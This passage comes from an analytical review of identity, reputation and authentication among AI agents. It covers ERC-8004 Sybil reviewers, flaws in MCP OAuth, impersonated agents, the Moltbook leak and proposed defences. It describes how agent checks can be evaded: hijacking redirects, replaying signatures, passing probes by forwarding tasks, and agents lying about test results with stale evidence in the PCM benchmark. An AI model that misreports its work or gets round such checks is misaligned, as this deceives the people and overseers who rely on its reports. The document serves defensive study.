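The funding rule may have missed these 80 wallets because it excludes reviewers whose first funder was a contract. The researchers found them separately, by looking for the person behind the contract. An attacker who reads the paper could evade the rule by funding wallets through a contract, or by withdrawing money for each wallet from a different exchange. The true share of fake reviewers could therefore be higher than the flagged percentages.

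### Who else shares a funder

They aren't a lower limit either, because unrelated people can have the same first funder. For example, two strangers who want to try ERC-8004 may each open a new wallet and fund it with $10 of currency from the same cryptocurrency exchange. Exchanges typically pay customers from ordinary accounts controlled by private keys, so removing contracts doesn't remove exchanges. Xiong and colleagues don't report excluding known exchange accounts or testing how much they affect the results.

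Suppose 100 strangers each get their first funds from one of ten exchange accounts, chosen at random. The chance that any one of them shares an account with nobody else is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.003%, so the rule would almost certainly flag all 100.

Platforms that help new users get started present the same difficulty. A company may send each customer's new wallet a few cents for fees, which makes it the first funder of all those wallets. The study acknowledges that platforms can explain bulk registrations and names several, but it doesn't apply the same reasoning to the funders of reviewers, which is a significant gap. It already used published lists of project addresses to identify who held the most registrations. The same method could be used to identify the largest funders and calculate how far the 90.6% falls when exchanges and platforms are excluded.

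Until someone does this, the numbers of ratings per reviewer offer a rough check. Combining the study's totals gives the following averages.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings per flagged reviewer | 2.8 | 630 | 41 |
| Ratings per other reviewer | 10.9 | 35 | 32 |

On BSC, flagged reviewers each wrote far more ratings than the others, which is consistent with a few automated accounts. On Base, the two groups differed little. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers each wrote only about a quarter as many ratings as the others, so many of them could be ordinary people who tried the registry once or twice. Ethereum's 73.5% is therefore the most likely of the three percentages to include many innocent people, although a few very active addresses can distort an average and a swindler might deliberately use each wallet only once.

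On Base, the funding rule flagged 713 of the 770 ratings that came with some proof of payment, or 92.6%, the same rate as for ratings without it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed payment does not indicate whether a rating is genuine, because anyone can type anything into the payment field.

The study also found that 669 ratings on Base cite the reference number of a real x402 payment. All but one of these payments went into the shared escrow account. Only 57 of the 770 ratings with receipts were not flagged, so at least 669 − 57 = 612 flagged ratings point to a real payment. An operator could have copied somebody else's reference number, since they are public, or paid itself through the escrow. The raters could also have been real customers whose wallets a platform had funded. The study doesn't rule this out, and a buyer would benefit from knowing whether it is true before discarding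 all 612 ratings.

Finally, reviewers who belong to one operator may still be honest. A monitoring company might check thousands of agents every day and post whether each one responds. Its accounts would share a funder, use the same few labels and post at a machine's pace. The draft on Ethereum's site let an agent authorise one reviewer to post many times, and gave watchtowers that monitor agents as an example, so the designers evidently had such services in mind. Common labels on Ethereum include liveness, reachability and response time. Such ratings are a problem only if a buyer mistakes 20 accounts of one company for 20 independent customers.

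### Scores with the flagged ratings removed

Xiong and colleagues measured the damage by removing every flagged rating and recalculating each agent's average.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged ratings | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Agents with both flagged and other ratings | 164 | 154 | 2,677 |
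| Median change in their score after removal | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

The main effect on BSC and Base is that most reputations disappear. If the flags are right, a buyer on Base can learn something from the ratings of only 3,770 of 28,592 agents. If some flags are wrong, the number is higher, but most of the remaining ratings still lack evidence of a purchase.

Scores can be recalculated without the flagged ratings only for agents that also had unflagged ones. On Ethereum, these agents' scores fell by a median of 11 points, as expected if the flagged reviewers had been praising their own agents. The fall was largest, at 15.9 points, among agents that had a valid file and listed a service. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of them. These are the agents buyers would be most likely to hire, so Xiong and colleagues suggest that attackers chose them on purpose. The evidence is consistent with this,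 but agents with a working service would also attract more real users, including some who share an exchange.

On BSC, however, scores rose by about 9 points after the flagged ratings were removed. The typical score on Base barely moved, though the average rose by 5.2 points. An earlier version of the study flagged a slightly different set of ratings and put the median rise on Base at 9.0 points, so the median rise depends heavily on which ratings the rule flags.

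Higher scores after the flagged reviewers are removed are at least as likely to be a side effect of averaging as a sign that those reviewers were smearing rivals. The largest group on BSC mostly posted 70s, which lower the average of an agent whose other ratings are 80 or 90, whatever the reviewers intended. On Base, a 0 or 1 under a yes-or-no label has the same effect. The researchers calculated these changes from averages across all labels, after showing that such averages mix incompatible scales. Repeating the comparison within single labels would give a better idea of who was praising and who was smearing.

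It is also strange that anyone would rate thousands of agents that nobody can hire. The raters may want their accounts to look active, because blockchain projects sometimes give free tokens to early users, and someone with many active accounts can collect many shares. This is a guess, but people on BSC are clearly interested in rewards. Of the website services there whose descriptions the researchers could classify, 83.3% concerned rewards and task farming. If that is the motive, the ratings harm buyers mainly by making the few useful ones harder to find.

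### Publishing signals and leaving the filtering to others

The designers never claimed that the raw scores could be trusted. In the draft on Ethereum's site, they describe the protocol's contribution as making signals public in a common format, and they leave the filtering to others. They held this position before the measurements were made. The live contract calculates an average only if the caller supplies a list of reviewers to include. A carelessly written program can still get around this by fetching the full list of the agent's reviewers from the registry and passing it back.

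This division of labour has some advantages. Public records let outsiders trace the funding of 3,767 reviewer accounts across the three blockchains, which would be impossible on a private platform that hid its reviewers. A buyer who knows three reliable reviewers can also ignore all the others.

Filtering only works if useful ratings remain. A purchasing agent that filtered out the flagged reviewers on Base would find no ratings for most agents, and a better filter can't add the missing ratings from honest customers. The format the designers describe as common also doesn't give scores a common meaning, since a 1 means "yes" from one reviewer and "terrible" from another.

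The earlier draft limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent's permission for each reviewer, but the live registry has neither rule. In the *ERC-8004* forum thread, one participant argued for making the score optional and for removing the permission requirement, which they said held back feedback without solving the Sybil problem.

The measurements partly support the participant. On Ethereum, where the suspected fraud is mostly praise, the old rule that reviewers needed the permission of an agent's owner would have achieved little, because a swindler would have authorised his own 200 addresses. On Base, reviewers rated huge numbers of agents that had no file. The rule would have made that much harder, unless the reviewers also owned the agents. Restoring it would also let sellers choose their reviewers again.

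Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes, the easiest of which address careless use more than fraud. The registry could define one test for whether an agent is active and hide the placeholders from searches. It could also give each label a unit and a permitted range, and reserve one label for an overall rating. These changes would keep a revenue figure out of an average of scores out of 100, but they wouldn't stop anyone from posting fake scores of 100.

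To limit manipulation, the researchers want the registry to offer a more robust average and cap each reviewer's influence. One address on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Because an attacker can get around a per-address cap by opening more addresses, the researchers also propose capping the combined influence of addresses that share a funder. This would have contained the 20 prolific reviewers on BSC. It would also make everyone who withdrew money from the same exchange share one small quota, unless the registry kept an up-to-date list of exchanges.

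Requiring proof of payment looks more promising, provided that the registry verifies it. Whether it deters fraud depends on where the money goes. A fraudster who pays himself $20 loses only the transaction fees. If the payment has to go through an escrow service that keeps, say, 10%, each fake rating costs him about $2, or some 740 times the current price on Base. Honest customers would pay the same $2 but would have an invoice checked in return. The researchers also suggest making influence over a score more expensive when more money depends on it, for instance by requiring a deposit that reviewers forfeit if they lose a dispute.

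Participants in the *ERC-8004* thread had proposed deposits earlier, but from the agents. One suggested that an agent should stake more money to take on more valuable jobs, and lose part of it if independent judges upheld a complaint. This would make 10,000 fake agents 10,000 times as expensive as one. It would also require someone to appoint and pay the judges, which is a lot of administration for a market where the median paid agent had earned 70 cents.

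Xiong and colleagues disclosed their main findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after receiving their comments. The fixes that the paper describes as in use come from developers who build on the standard. One modified version of the contracts limits ratings to between 0 and 100. A service called Helixa ignores the registry's average and computes its own score for agents on Base, but this helps only buyers who use Helixa. In the *ERC-8004* thread, another group has proposed an extension that would record security audits, certifications and endorsements as attestations without changing the core standard, though buyers would have to decide which auditors to believe.

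## How identity checks fare in live services

Anyone can read ERC-8004's records, but most services that agents use keep theirs private. Outsiders can probe these services from the public internet, learn from leaks, or rely on figures from the security companies that protect them.

### Tool servers that anyone can use

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, probed MCP servers that give agents access to tools and data over the internet. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for text typical of MCP and found 28,715 addresses. A script sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

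| Login required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.6% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.5% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.0% |

Some servers can reasonably go without a login, such as one that offers public weather data. The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers, and most seemed to be tests or demonstrations. But one, which a business had meant for internal use, let anyone search more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

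The 40.6% is a share of network addresses, and one service can have several. When the researchers later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they discarded 387 as redundant, so the full list probably contains many duplicates too. The search engines may also miss servers behind firewalls, and those servers could be better protected.

### Flaws in all 119 logins tested

With OAuth, a program sends its user to a login page. If the user approves, the login service sends a one-time code to the program's return address, and the program exchanges the code for an access token. Many MCP servers let any program register itself for this process because there are too many agent programs to approve by hand.

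Suppose the swindler registers a program with the login service for the furniture maker's ledger and gives his own website as the return address. He then sends the bookkeeper a link to the genuine login page. If she approves the request, the service sends the code to the swindler, who can use the ledger as if he were the furniture maker's agent. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 114 accepted any return address from an anonymous program. On 72, the approval page didn't show where the code would go.

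The tests covered nine types of flaw. The researchers recorded a normal login and looked for missing safeguards in the traffic. To find flaws that the traffic alone didn't show, they changed one detail, such as the return address, and checked whether the server still accepted the request. They then reviewed the tool's 379 alerts by hand and rejected 54. All 119 servers had at least one flaw. The study reports 325 flaws in total, although its counts for the nine types add up to 335.

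The 119 weren't a random sample. The tests needed servers that let programs register themselves, and only 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised this feature. The researchers then removed duplicates, servers that failed to connect, and 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well be among the better-protected ones. The results therefore cover only servers that an outsider could access well enough to test.

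To limit harm, the researchers tested only publicly reachable servers. They used their own accounts, replayed only their own login codes and didn't try to get around access controls. They stopped once they had confirmed a flaw, and attempted complete account takeovers only in a controlled environment. They reported confirmed flaws to the vendors, which led to nine entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. These rules are ethical ones, and Zhou and colleagues don't discuss the law or mention asking operators for permission. Whether such testing is lawful without permission depends on the country.

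A tool server's login matters for trust between agents mainly because a thief with a stolen token can act as somebody else's agent. The purchasing agent couldn't tell from even a perfect login whether the invoicing agent is honest. Zhou and colleagues did not measure logins between A2A agents, which they leave for future work.

Zhou and colleagues cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that MCP servers commonly reuse a saved authorisation regardless of who makes the next call. As a result, one agent can gain access through another's login.

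### A fake agent and a disguised one

A program visiting a website normally identifies itself with a User-Agent, a line of text that it can fill with any name. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports figures from the security company Cequence for October 2026. In one week, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. The visits came from attackers testing stolen passwords in bulk, and every one went to the sign-in page and ended in an error.

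That was about one and a half times as many visits as Cequence counted from all genuine agents in five industries that week. One attacker can easily make hundreds of thousands of visits to one site, so the count doesn't show that most agents are fake. The figures also come from Cequence's own customers, and the vendor benefits from publicizing a week like this one. A second vendor, DataDome, measured impersonation as a share of each agent's traffic and got a much smaller number. According to TechIntelPro, PerplexityBot, an AI search company's web crawler, had the highest share, with nearly 2.4% of requests fraudulent.

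Cequence also found the opposite disguise, an automated visitor posing as a customer's desktop browser. Its traffic appeared on a telecom carrier's sites the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitor signed in, passed the extra security check, read bills and put phones in shopping carts.

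The disguise failed when a new version of the browser came out. The carrier's customers switched to the new version over about two weeks, but its share of this traffic jumped from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours. This is good evidence that one operator was running a fleet of browsers. The link to the new personal agent seems to rest mostly on timing. The carrier let the visits continue under monitoring because they looked automated but not malicious.

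Cequence advises sites to judge visitors by what they do and ignore the name they give. The advice is sensible, but Cequence sells a product that does this, which SecurityBrief UK describes. Cequence says behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one brand in 31 days, and that ordinary bot detection would have missed about 82% of them. *When AI Agents Become Bots* (Harrell, 2026), by Cequence's director of product marketing, describes a 31-day campaign that is probably the same one, and traces it to an open-source library for AI assistants, not a criminal botnet. Some of the attempts Cequence counted as unauthorised may therefore have come from people's own assistants using their owners' accounts.

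### How a signed request proves a name

A site can check an agent's name if the agent signs its requests. Web Bot Auth, which a working group of the IETF is developing, uses the same kind of key pair as a signed Agent Card, but the agent signs each web request instead of a document. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the group's September draft, describe the procedure:

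1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys, usually at a fixed location on its own web domain.
2. For each request, the agent puts together a short text with the name of the site it is visiting, the web address of the keys, the current time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key. It signs this text with the private key.
3. The agent sends the request along with the signature, the address of the keys and a list of what the signature covers.
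4. The site fetches the keys from that address over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy, and picks the one with the matching fingerprint.
5. The site reconstructs the text from the request it received, then checks the signature and the expiry time.

A successful check shows that the sender holds a key published at that address. As with signed Agent Cards, the site's operator also has to know which address belongs to the real agent, because an impostor can sign under their own address and put the real agent's name in the User-Agent header.

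A site can also misidentify a visitor if it stores keys without recording the address each one came from. Suppose the swindler first visits under his own address, and the site saves his key. On his next visit he gives the accounting firm's address but signs with his own key. The site finds the saved key, accepts the signature and credits the visit to the firm. The firm can't detect this, because the site never contacts the firm's server. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up each key together with its address.

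Another risk is that someone copies a signature and reuses it. A signature must cover the site's name but need not cover the page, the action or the content. If it covers only the name, anyone who obtains the signed request, for example at a server that relays traffic, can attach the signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. A signature made for reading a price list could then be used to place an order. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and agents can choose to cover more of the request.

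### Stolen keys and unknown principals

Stolen keys are harder to handle because the protocol has no way to revoke them. The operator can remove a stolen key from its published list, but each site will accept the key until it refreshes its copy of the list. The draft's sample list allows sites to keep a copy for a day. Meunier and Major suggest that short-lived signatures work faster, but these only help against someone reusing a copied signature. A thief who has the key can sign new requests with current timestamps.

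The signature also doesn't identify the principal, the person or company the agent acts for. Meunier and Major leave out user identity and delegation, and they advise against keys tied to individual people because sites could use them for tracking. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that an agent booking a flight through a rented remote browser acts for the traveller, not for a single company. If the browser company signs for all its customers, an honest customer and a swindler can appear to a site under the same identity.

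Many people who run agents may not be able to sign at all. In a July draft for the same working group, Shivdeep Singh (2026) notes that the protocol relies on each operator to host its own list of keys, but many agents belong to individuals and small operators. An operator that does sign can abandon a web address with a bad record and start again at another. The protocol doesn't prevent this whitewashing, because Meunier and Major designed it for honest agents whose operators want sites to recognise them.

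Agents that never identify themselves remain the largest gap. The marketplace could have rejected all 414,210 fake visits if the real agent signed every request and the marketplace knew it. If the real agent signs only some requests, an unsigned visit could be genuine. The carrier's disguised visitor gave no agent's name to check. The browser update shows that at least one shopping agent did not imitate human behaviour perfectly, although Akamai, which also sells protection against bots, claims that such agents now do.

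In August 2026, the *Web Bot Auth directory* from Lumar, a website analysis company, rated the protocol as in "early production" and still niche on the open web. OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent, and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs by default. Lumar lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai among the companies that check signatures. Google signs only part of its bots' traffic, according to *Beyond Headers and Handshakes*, a blog post by the vendor NameOcean. Nobody appears to have published what share of agent traffic is signed.

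### What the Moltbook leak exposed

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in January 2026, identified agents by API keys, which it stored in a database. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that its researchers found this database open to the public. Moltbook's web pages contained a key to the database, which is normal for the database product it used as long as the developer sets rules for who may see which records. Moltbook hadn't set any, so anyone with the key could read and change everything.

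Moltbook's leaked database contained API keys for about 1.5 million agents. Each key gave full control of its agent's account, so anyone who had it could impersonate the agent and take over its karma, Moltbook's reputation score, which stood at 502,223 for one agent. Wiz edited a live post to prove that outsiders could edit posts, but it doesn't report that anyone actually hijacked an agent. Outsiders could still edit posts for 75 minutes after the first repair, and Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz first made contact.

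If Moltbook had used signatures, it would have needed to store only public keys, and reading the database wouldn't have let anybody pose as an agent. An intruder who could change the database could still have done so by replacing an agent's public key with their own.

The database listed only about 17,000 owners, with an average of 88 agents each. Wiz counted accounts, which it calls human owners, though one person may have several. It is unclear from the average whether most owners had dozens of agents or a few had hundreds of thousands. Moltbook set no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, so a simple program could have created millions.

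Gal Nagli of Wiz called the network "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026). The 17,000 accounts support the claim about fleets, but they can't show how many posts came from language models and how many from people, who could easily post as agents. Signatures wouldn't have settled this either, because a simple script can also use an authenticated agent identity (*Proof-of-Agentness*, 2026).

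### Few Agent Cards, and no count of signatures

Nobody appears to have counted how many Agent Cards are signed and how many are not. In the largest search for cards, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains. They don't report how many of the cards were signed.

*Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) checked 22,341 hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer APIs and found 65 with an agent card. Only 10 of these cards passed every format check, and 15 were at an old location where current A2A software doesn't look. Lane doesn't count signatures either.

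The only published count of signed agent cards seems to be a very small one in Pico's *I audited 18 A2A agent cards. 17 graded F*. In May 2026, none of the 17 cards from other operators was signed. The eighteenth was from Pico's own service, AgentLair, which came first under scoring rules Pico had helped write. Even if the 17 were a random sample, finding no signatures would be compatible with as many as about 16% of all cards being signed.

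### The impostors nobody counts

A site can count an impostor only after something gives it away, so

detected impostors = all impostors × detection rate.

A site's operators know how many impostors they caught, but usually not how many there were or what share they caught. If they catch 100 in a month, there may have been 110 or 10,000.

The impostors a live service catches aren't typical of all those it faces. Suppose 900 crude impostors and 100 careful ones, which behave like ordinary shopping agents, try to sign in to a marketplace. If the site catches 95% of the crude ones and 5% of the careful ones, it records 860 cases, of which 855 are crude and 5 are careful. Careful impostors are 10% of the total but only 0.6% of the recorded cases, and they make up 95 of the 140 that get through.

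The 414,210 visits to the marketplace were very crude impersonations. The telecom carrier's visitor was more careful, and the carrier might never have noticed it if its operator had spread the browser update over two weeks. Careful impersonation is also hard to detect in Agent Cards. The reviewers who found one malicious and 27 suspicious cards among the 310 judged only the text, so they would probably have labelled a good copy of the accounting firm's card as benign.

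At Moltbook, a message sent with an agent's stolen key would have looked like any other message from that agent. Wiz says another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same vulnerability, so attackers may have found it too. The lack of reported takeovers is weak evidence that none happened.

Unlike researchers in a laboratory, operators of live services don't know who is posing as whom, so they can't count the impersonations that work. This also makes trends hard to interpret. If a security vendor doubles its detection rate, it will report twice as many impostors even if the number of attacks hasn't changed.

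## How proposed defences perform in their designers' tests

Designers who test a defence create the impostors, so they can count exactly how many get through. The counts cover only the attacks the designers thought of and chose to include.

Most of the defences below deal with one or two of the buyer's four questions: who holds the key, which principal the agent acts for, whether it has the skills it claims, and how it has behaved before. One defence, AgentValve, limits how much a buyer can lose by getting the answers wrong.

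### A signed challenge and a trial task

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with keys and partly with skill. Whoever sets up an agent generates two key pairs and registers a decentralised identifier for it on a blockchain. One key controls the registration, and the agent signs its everyday messages with the other, so a thief who steals the signing key can't change the registration. The agent then collects credentials from issuers, who check its origin, language model and tools. An issuer might also run a standard set of tests and include the agent's score in the credential.

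When the purchasing agent meets an invoicing agent, the identity check has four steps:

1. The purchasing agent sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The invoicing agent puts the number together with the relevant credentials and signs the package.
3. The purchasing agent looks up the invoicing agent's public key, then checks the signature and the number. A matching number shows that the reply is new and not a recording.
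4. The purchasing agent checks that each credential names this agent, hasn't expired and comes from an issuer on its own list.

Credentials go out of date, so AgentDID adds two checks of the agent's current state. In the readiness probe, the agent gets a short task with a deadline, such as summarising a text, looking up the date and computing the text's digital fingerprint. In the context check, both agents compute fingerprints of their conversation so far and compare them. A mismatch may mean one agent has lost part of the history.

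Xu and colleagues assume that an attacker can control the network and any number of agents, but that issuers do their checks properly and whoever sets up an identity does so correctly. From this they prove that the attacker has a negligible chance of passing as another agent, since that would require forging a signature or a credential.

Their proof about the agent's state is less convincing. It defines readiness as behaviour the probe can observe, so any agent that passes is ready by definition. A swindler could pass by forwarding the task to a capable agent, signing the answer and returning it before the deadline. A matching fingerprint shows that an agent can produce a copy of the conversation, but not that its language model is using it. In the prototype, a language model also helps to judge the answers to the probe, and the proof doesn't cover the possibility that an agent could talk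 the judge into passing it.

Xu and colleagues cite LevelBlue's attack, which used an exaggerated Agent Card, as a reason to check an agent's state, but they don't run that attack or any other against AgentDID. Their experiments measure speed and cost. The complete check took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or 50 pairs ran it at once. That is slow but tolerable for a $20 job. The test's 50 pairs are far fewer than the millions of agents the design is meant for.

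Registering an identity cost an estimated $0.88, based on average fees for the year to November 2025. At the lower fees and exchange rate that Zhang and colleagues use for AgentValve, registration would cost 1.5 to 7 cents. A swindler could then buy 200 identities for $3 to $15 but would still need an issuer's help to give them useful credentials.

### Who authorised the agent

A certificate can show which organisation an agent belongs to. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose that each organisation run a certificate authority for its own agents, with no shared authority above them. Before carrying out a request, the recipient would check the sender's certificate, compare the sender's model, tools and standing instructions with an approved configuration, and apply three policy checks. As with signed Agent Cards, the furniture maker would still need to know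 which authority belongs to the accounting firm.

Membership of an organisation doesn't authorise everything an agent asks to do. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, addresses this with Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol in which a separate service, the signer, holds the signing keys and agents hold none. The signer decides which tool calls to allow and records them in a log. A short fingerprint covers the whole log, so anyone who has the fingerprint can detect a change to an old entry.

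Authority in PCM starts with a named person who approves exact terms. In Ghosh's example, Alice approves refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour, and the signer turns her approval into a signed grant. The receiving agent accepts a request for $120 and rejects one for $500. If Alice allows it, an agent can pass the grant on, but only with the same or tighter limits, and the receiver checks every link back to her. Ghosh also imitated a faulty signer by using the real key to sign 11 invalid grants, and the receiver rejected them all.

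This seems to provide the record that A2A's delegation chains lack, but only among agents that share a signer, because every grant in a message must be signed with the same key as the message. That rule prevents an attacker from presenting authority from one log in another. But if the accounting firm and the furniture maker run separate signers, the invoicing agent can't forward the furniture maker's grant to a payments agent. Chains like this one, which run through several companies, are the hardest cases in A2A.

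### Claims backed by records the sender can't write

PCM also covers a small part of an agent's past conduct. An agent can claim that a set of software tests passed, that a person approved something, that it reached a certain internet host, or that it wrote a certain file. It backs the claim with records from the signer's log. For important jobs, a separate program runs the tool and reports the result to the signer, so the agent has no chance to misreport it.

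The receiver marks each claim "proven", "unproven" or "failed". A claim is proven if a record written by someone other than the agent supports it. It is unproven if, for instance, the only support is the agent's own report. It fails if the evidence is invalid or contradicts the claim, and the receiver must then reject the whole message.

The assumed attacker fully controls the sending agent. It can invent claims, pick which records to show, replay old messages and run other agents. It can't control the signer or make the programs that report to the signer send it false information.

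Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs, which included software tests, web requests and human approvals. Of these, 712 contained lies of 16 types.

| What the receiver relies on | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| Models of six existing protocols, one at a time | 504 to 712 |
| Three of those models combined | About 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

PCM rejected 626 of the lies, flagged another 76 as unproven and accepted the other ten. The headline error rate of 1.4% counts only those ten because it assumes that a receiver won't act on a flagged message as if it were true. A receiver that did would accept 86 lies, or 12%. Ghosh recommends treating flagged messages as testimony, which leaves much of the decision about how to use them to whoever programs the receiver.

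### True records of things that have changed

All ten accepted lies relied on stale evidence. The sender cited a genuine record of tests passing, but somebody had since changed the code and the tests now failed.

PCM proves that an event happened, but not that its result still holds. It also can't show a receiver what the sender has left out, so a later failure can stay hidden. The receiver can demand recent evidence or check that the files haven't changed, and one of Ghosh's programs helps by showing how old the evidence is. These checks only reduce the problem, since code can change a minute after a test.

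The 1.4% is therefore a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker could achieve. It depends on how many of the 712 lies used stale evidence, and Ghosh chose the mix. An attacker who had read the paper would send only lies that cite stale evidence whenever it had an old success to use. The published confidence interval of 0.8 to 2.6% doesn't account for this, because it describes chance variation among messages like those in the benchmark.

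A recent record can also mislead. Some test programs report success even when they are configured to run no tests. PCM would correctly record that the command had succeeded, so Ghosh tells receivers to check the command against a list of commands they accept.

The strict rules can also block truthful messages. A claim about tests fails unless the command starts with the exact name of an approved test program, so the receiver rejects an honest claim from a programmer who started that program through a common launcher.

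### Trusting whoever keeps the log

With PCM, the buyer has to trust the signer instead of the agent. Anyone who obtains the signer's key can forge messages, approvals and records, because one key signs all three. Outside witnesses can countersign the log, which makes changes to its history detectable, but they don't countersign messages or approvals.

This arrangement makes sense inside an honest company whose agent might hallucinate or follow a hidden instruction. The company can run the signer on a separate machine that the agent can't access. In the invoicing market, though, the dishonest party may be the company. If the swindler runs both the invoicing agent and its signer, he can record an approval that nobody gave. The furniture maker has to decide whose signers to trust, much as it does with the signing keys for Agent Cards.

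PCM also relies on monitoring programs to report network connections, and Ghosh explicitly assumes they are honest. If an authorised monitor files a false report, the signer records it and signs the log as usual, so the receiver treats the false claim as proven.

### One author, both sides of the comparison

The gap between 10 accepted lies and 504 is less decisive than it looks, because Ghosh, who works at the company Cygnux Labs, designed the protocol, built the benchmark and modelled the rival products. The models are based on published specifications, and the test did not run the products themselves.

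Most of them also weren't designed to prove claims of this kind. A signed Agent Card identifies its publisher. Two of the other protocols record who authorised a purchase and on what terms, and another signs web requests. None of these lets a receiver check whether a software test passed. Plain A2A's acceptance of all 712 lies confirms what is clear from its specification, that it has no mechanism for checking them. The comparison is useful to a developer who assumed a secure login would be enough, but it doesn't show that PCM is better at what the other protocols were designed to do.

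Ghosh sensibly labelled the lies by what had actually happened, so PCM's own verdicts couldn't influence the labels, and published the code and the benchmark. Two checking programs with no shared code agreed on all 926 messages, which is good evidence that the rules are clear. But both programs accepted the same ten lies, so their agreement doesn't show that the rules are right.

Ghosh also used the benchmark to improve the protocol. For example, he found that a receiver might accept Alice's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one, and he added a rule to prevent this. The final score therefore probably includes lies that he had already changed the protocol to catch, so a new set of lies written by someone else would be a better test.

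### A limit on payments to strangers

A buyer can also accept that it will sometimes trust the wrong agent, and limit the damage when it does. AgentValve applies the flow bound to payments by letting an agent pay a stranger only if enough trust runs from the payer to the stranger through other agents.

Suppose the purchasing agent pays an invoicing agent $20 by way of a logistics agent they both know. A blockchain contract transfers the money and reserves 20 units of trust on each link of the route, so nobody can use the same trust for another payment. If the buyer is satisfied, the contract releases the units and adds a direct link worth 20 from the buyer to the seller. If the buyer complains, the reserved units are permanently lost. If the buyer says nothing before a deadline, the units become available again, but the contract doesn't add a link.

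The network starts from a few members, called TrustRoots, that everyone assumes are honest. The attacker can create unlimited identities, have them praise one another, and trade with honest agents.

To test AgentValve, Zhang and colleagues attached up to 10,000 fake identities to groups in a network built from real Ethereum payments, then repeated the test in an artificial network. They compared AgentValve with two simple rules, one that set payment limits in proportion to the number of positive ratings and one that used the value of reported deals. Both rules allowed 10,000 times as much money to reach the attacker with 10,000 fakes as with one, while AgentValve's limit stayed the same.

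Both results were certain if the program worked, because the comparison rules grow in proportion to the fakes by design and the theorem guarantees the fixed limit. The test shows that the prototype implements the theorem correctly, but it can't show how large the limit would be in a real market.

### What the limit costs honest agents

The tests of honest payments are more informative. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments, each worth at most about $12, between owners of ERC-8004 agents in the Ethereum network. Longer routes make it easier to find enough trust, but they also help a malicious buyer who pays honest sellers and then complains to destroy trust along the route.

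| Setting | Honest payments allowed | Most trust that $1 of an attacker's payments can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| One route of at most 2 links | 13 of 100 | $1 |
| Up to 8 routes of at most 10 links | 50 of 100 | $9 |

Half of the payments failed even at the looser setting, 44 because the network didn't contain enough trust under any setting and six because of the limits on routes.

Payments between strangers would succeed much less often than this result suggests, because Zhang and colleagues sampled only pairs with some route between them, and just 1.8% of all possible pairs in the network have one. If the sample is typical, a payment between two randomly chosen owners would succeed about once in 100 attempts. The network also rests on the optimistic assumption that the payer was satisfied with every past payment.

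In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, all test payments went through at the looser setting. AgentValve might therefore work well in a busy market, but it is difficult for a market to become that busy if the rule blocks most of the trade that would create new links.

Newcomers can join by buying trust from a TrustRoot for a non-refundable fee of one dollar per dollar of trust. An honest invoicing agent that wants its first $20 job would have to pay $20, but it could reuse that trust afterwards, spreading the fee over more jobs. A swindler who pays the same fee and steals $20 once makes no profit. This is the kind of entry fee that Friedman and Resnick analysed, except that it grows with the amount at risk. New buyers, however, can make a first payment through a TrustRoot without having any trust of their own.

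### When nobody complains

The fee doesn't deter theft if the victim doesn't notice it. A swindler can send a worthless report, keep the $20 and wait for the deadline. If the furniture maker hasn't complained by then, the swindler gets the reserved trust back and can use it to cheat the next customer. After ten customers he has taken $200 on a fee of $20, although the limit never rose above $20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentValve limits the risk at any one moment but not the total loss over time. Longer deadlines would give buyers more time to notice the theft, but they would also keep honest agents' trust reserved for longer.

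An attacker can also exploit the reservations directly. A malicious buyer can repeatedly make a payment and withhold feedback until the deadline, which stops honest buyers from using the route. The Ethereum network is particularly vulnerable to this. When Zhang and colleagues removed its most important link, 11.8% of the connected pairs lost their connection, compared with an average of 0.3% when they removed a random link.

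### Separate records for separate skills

An agent's record may also be truthful but irrelevant. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of work and giving more weight to thoroughly checked results.

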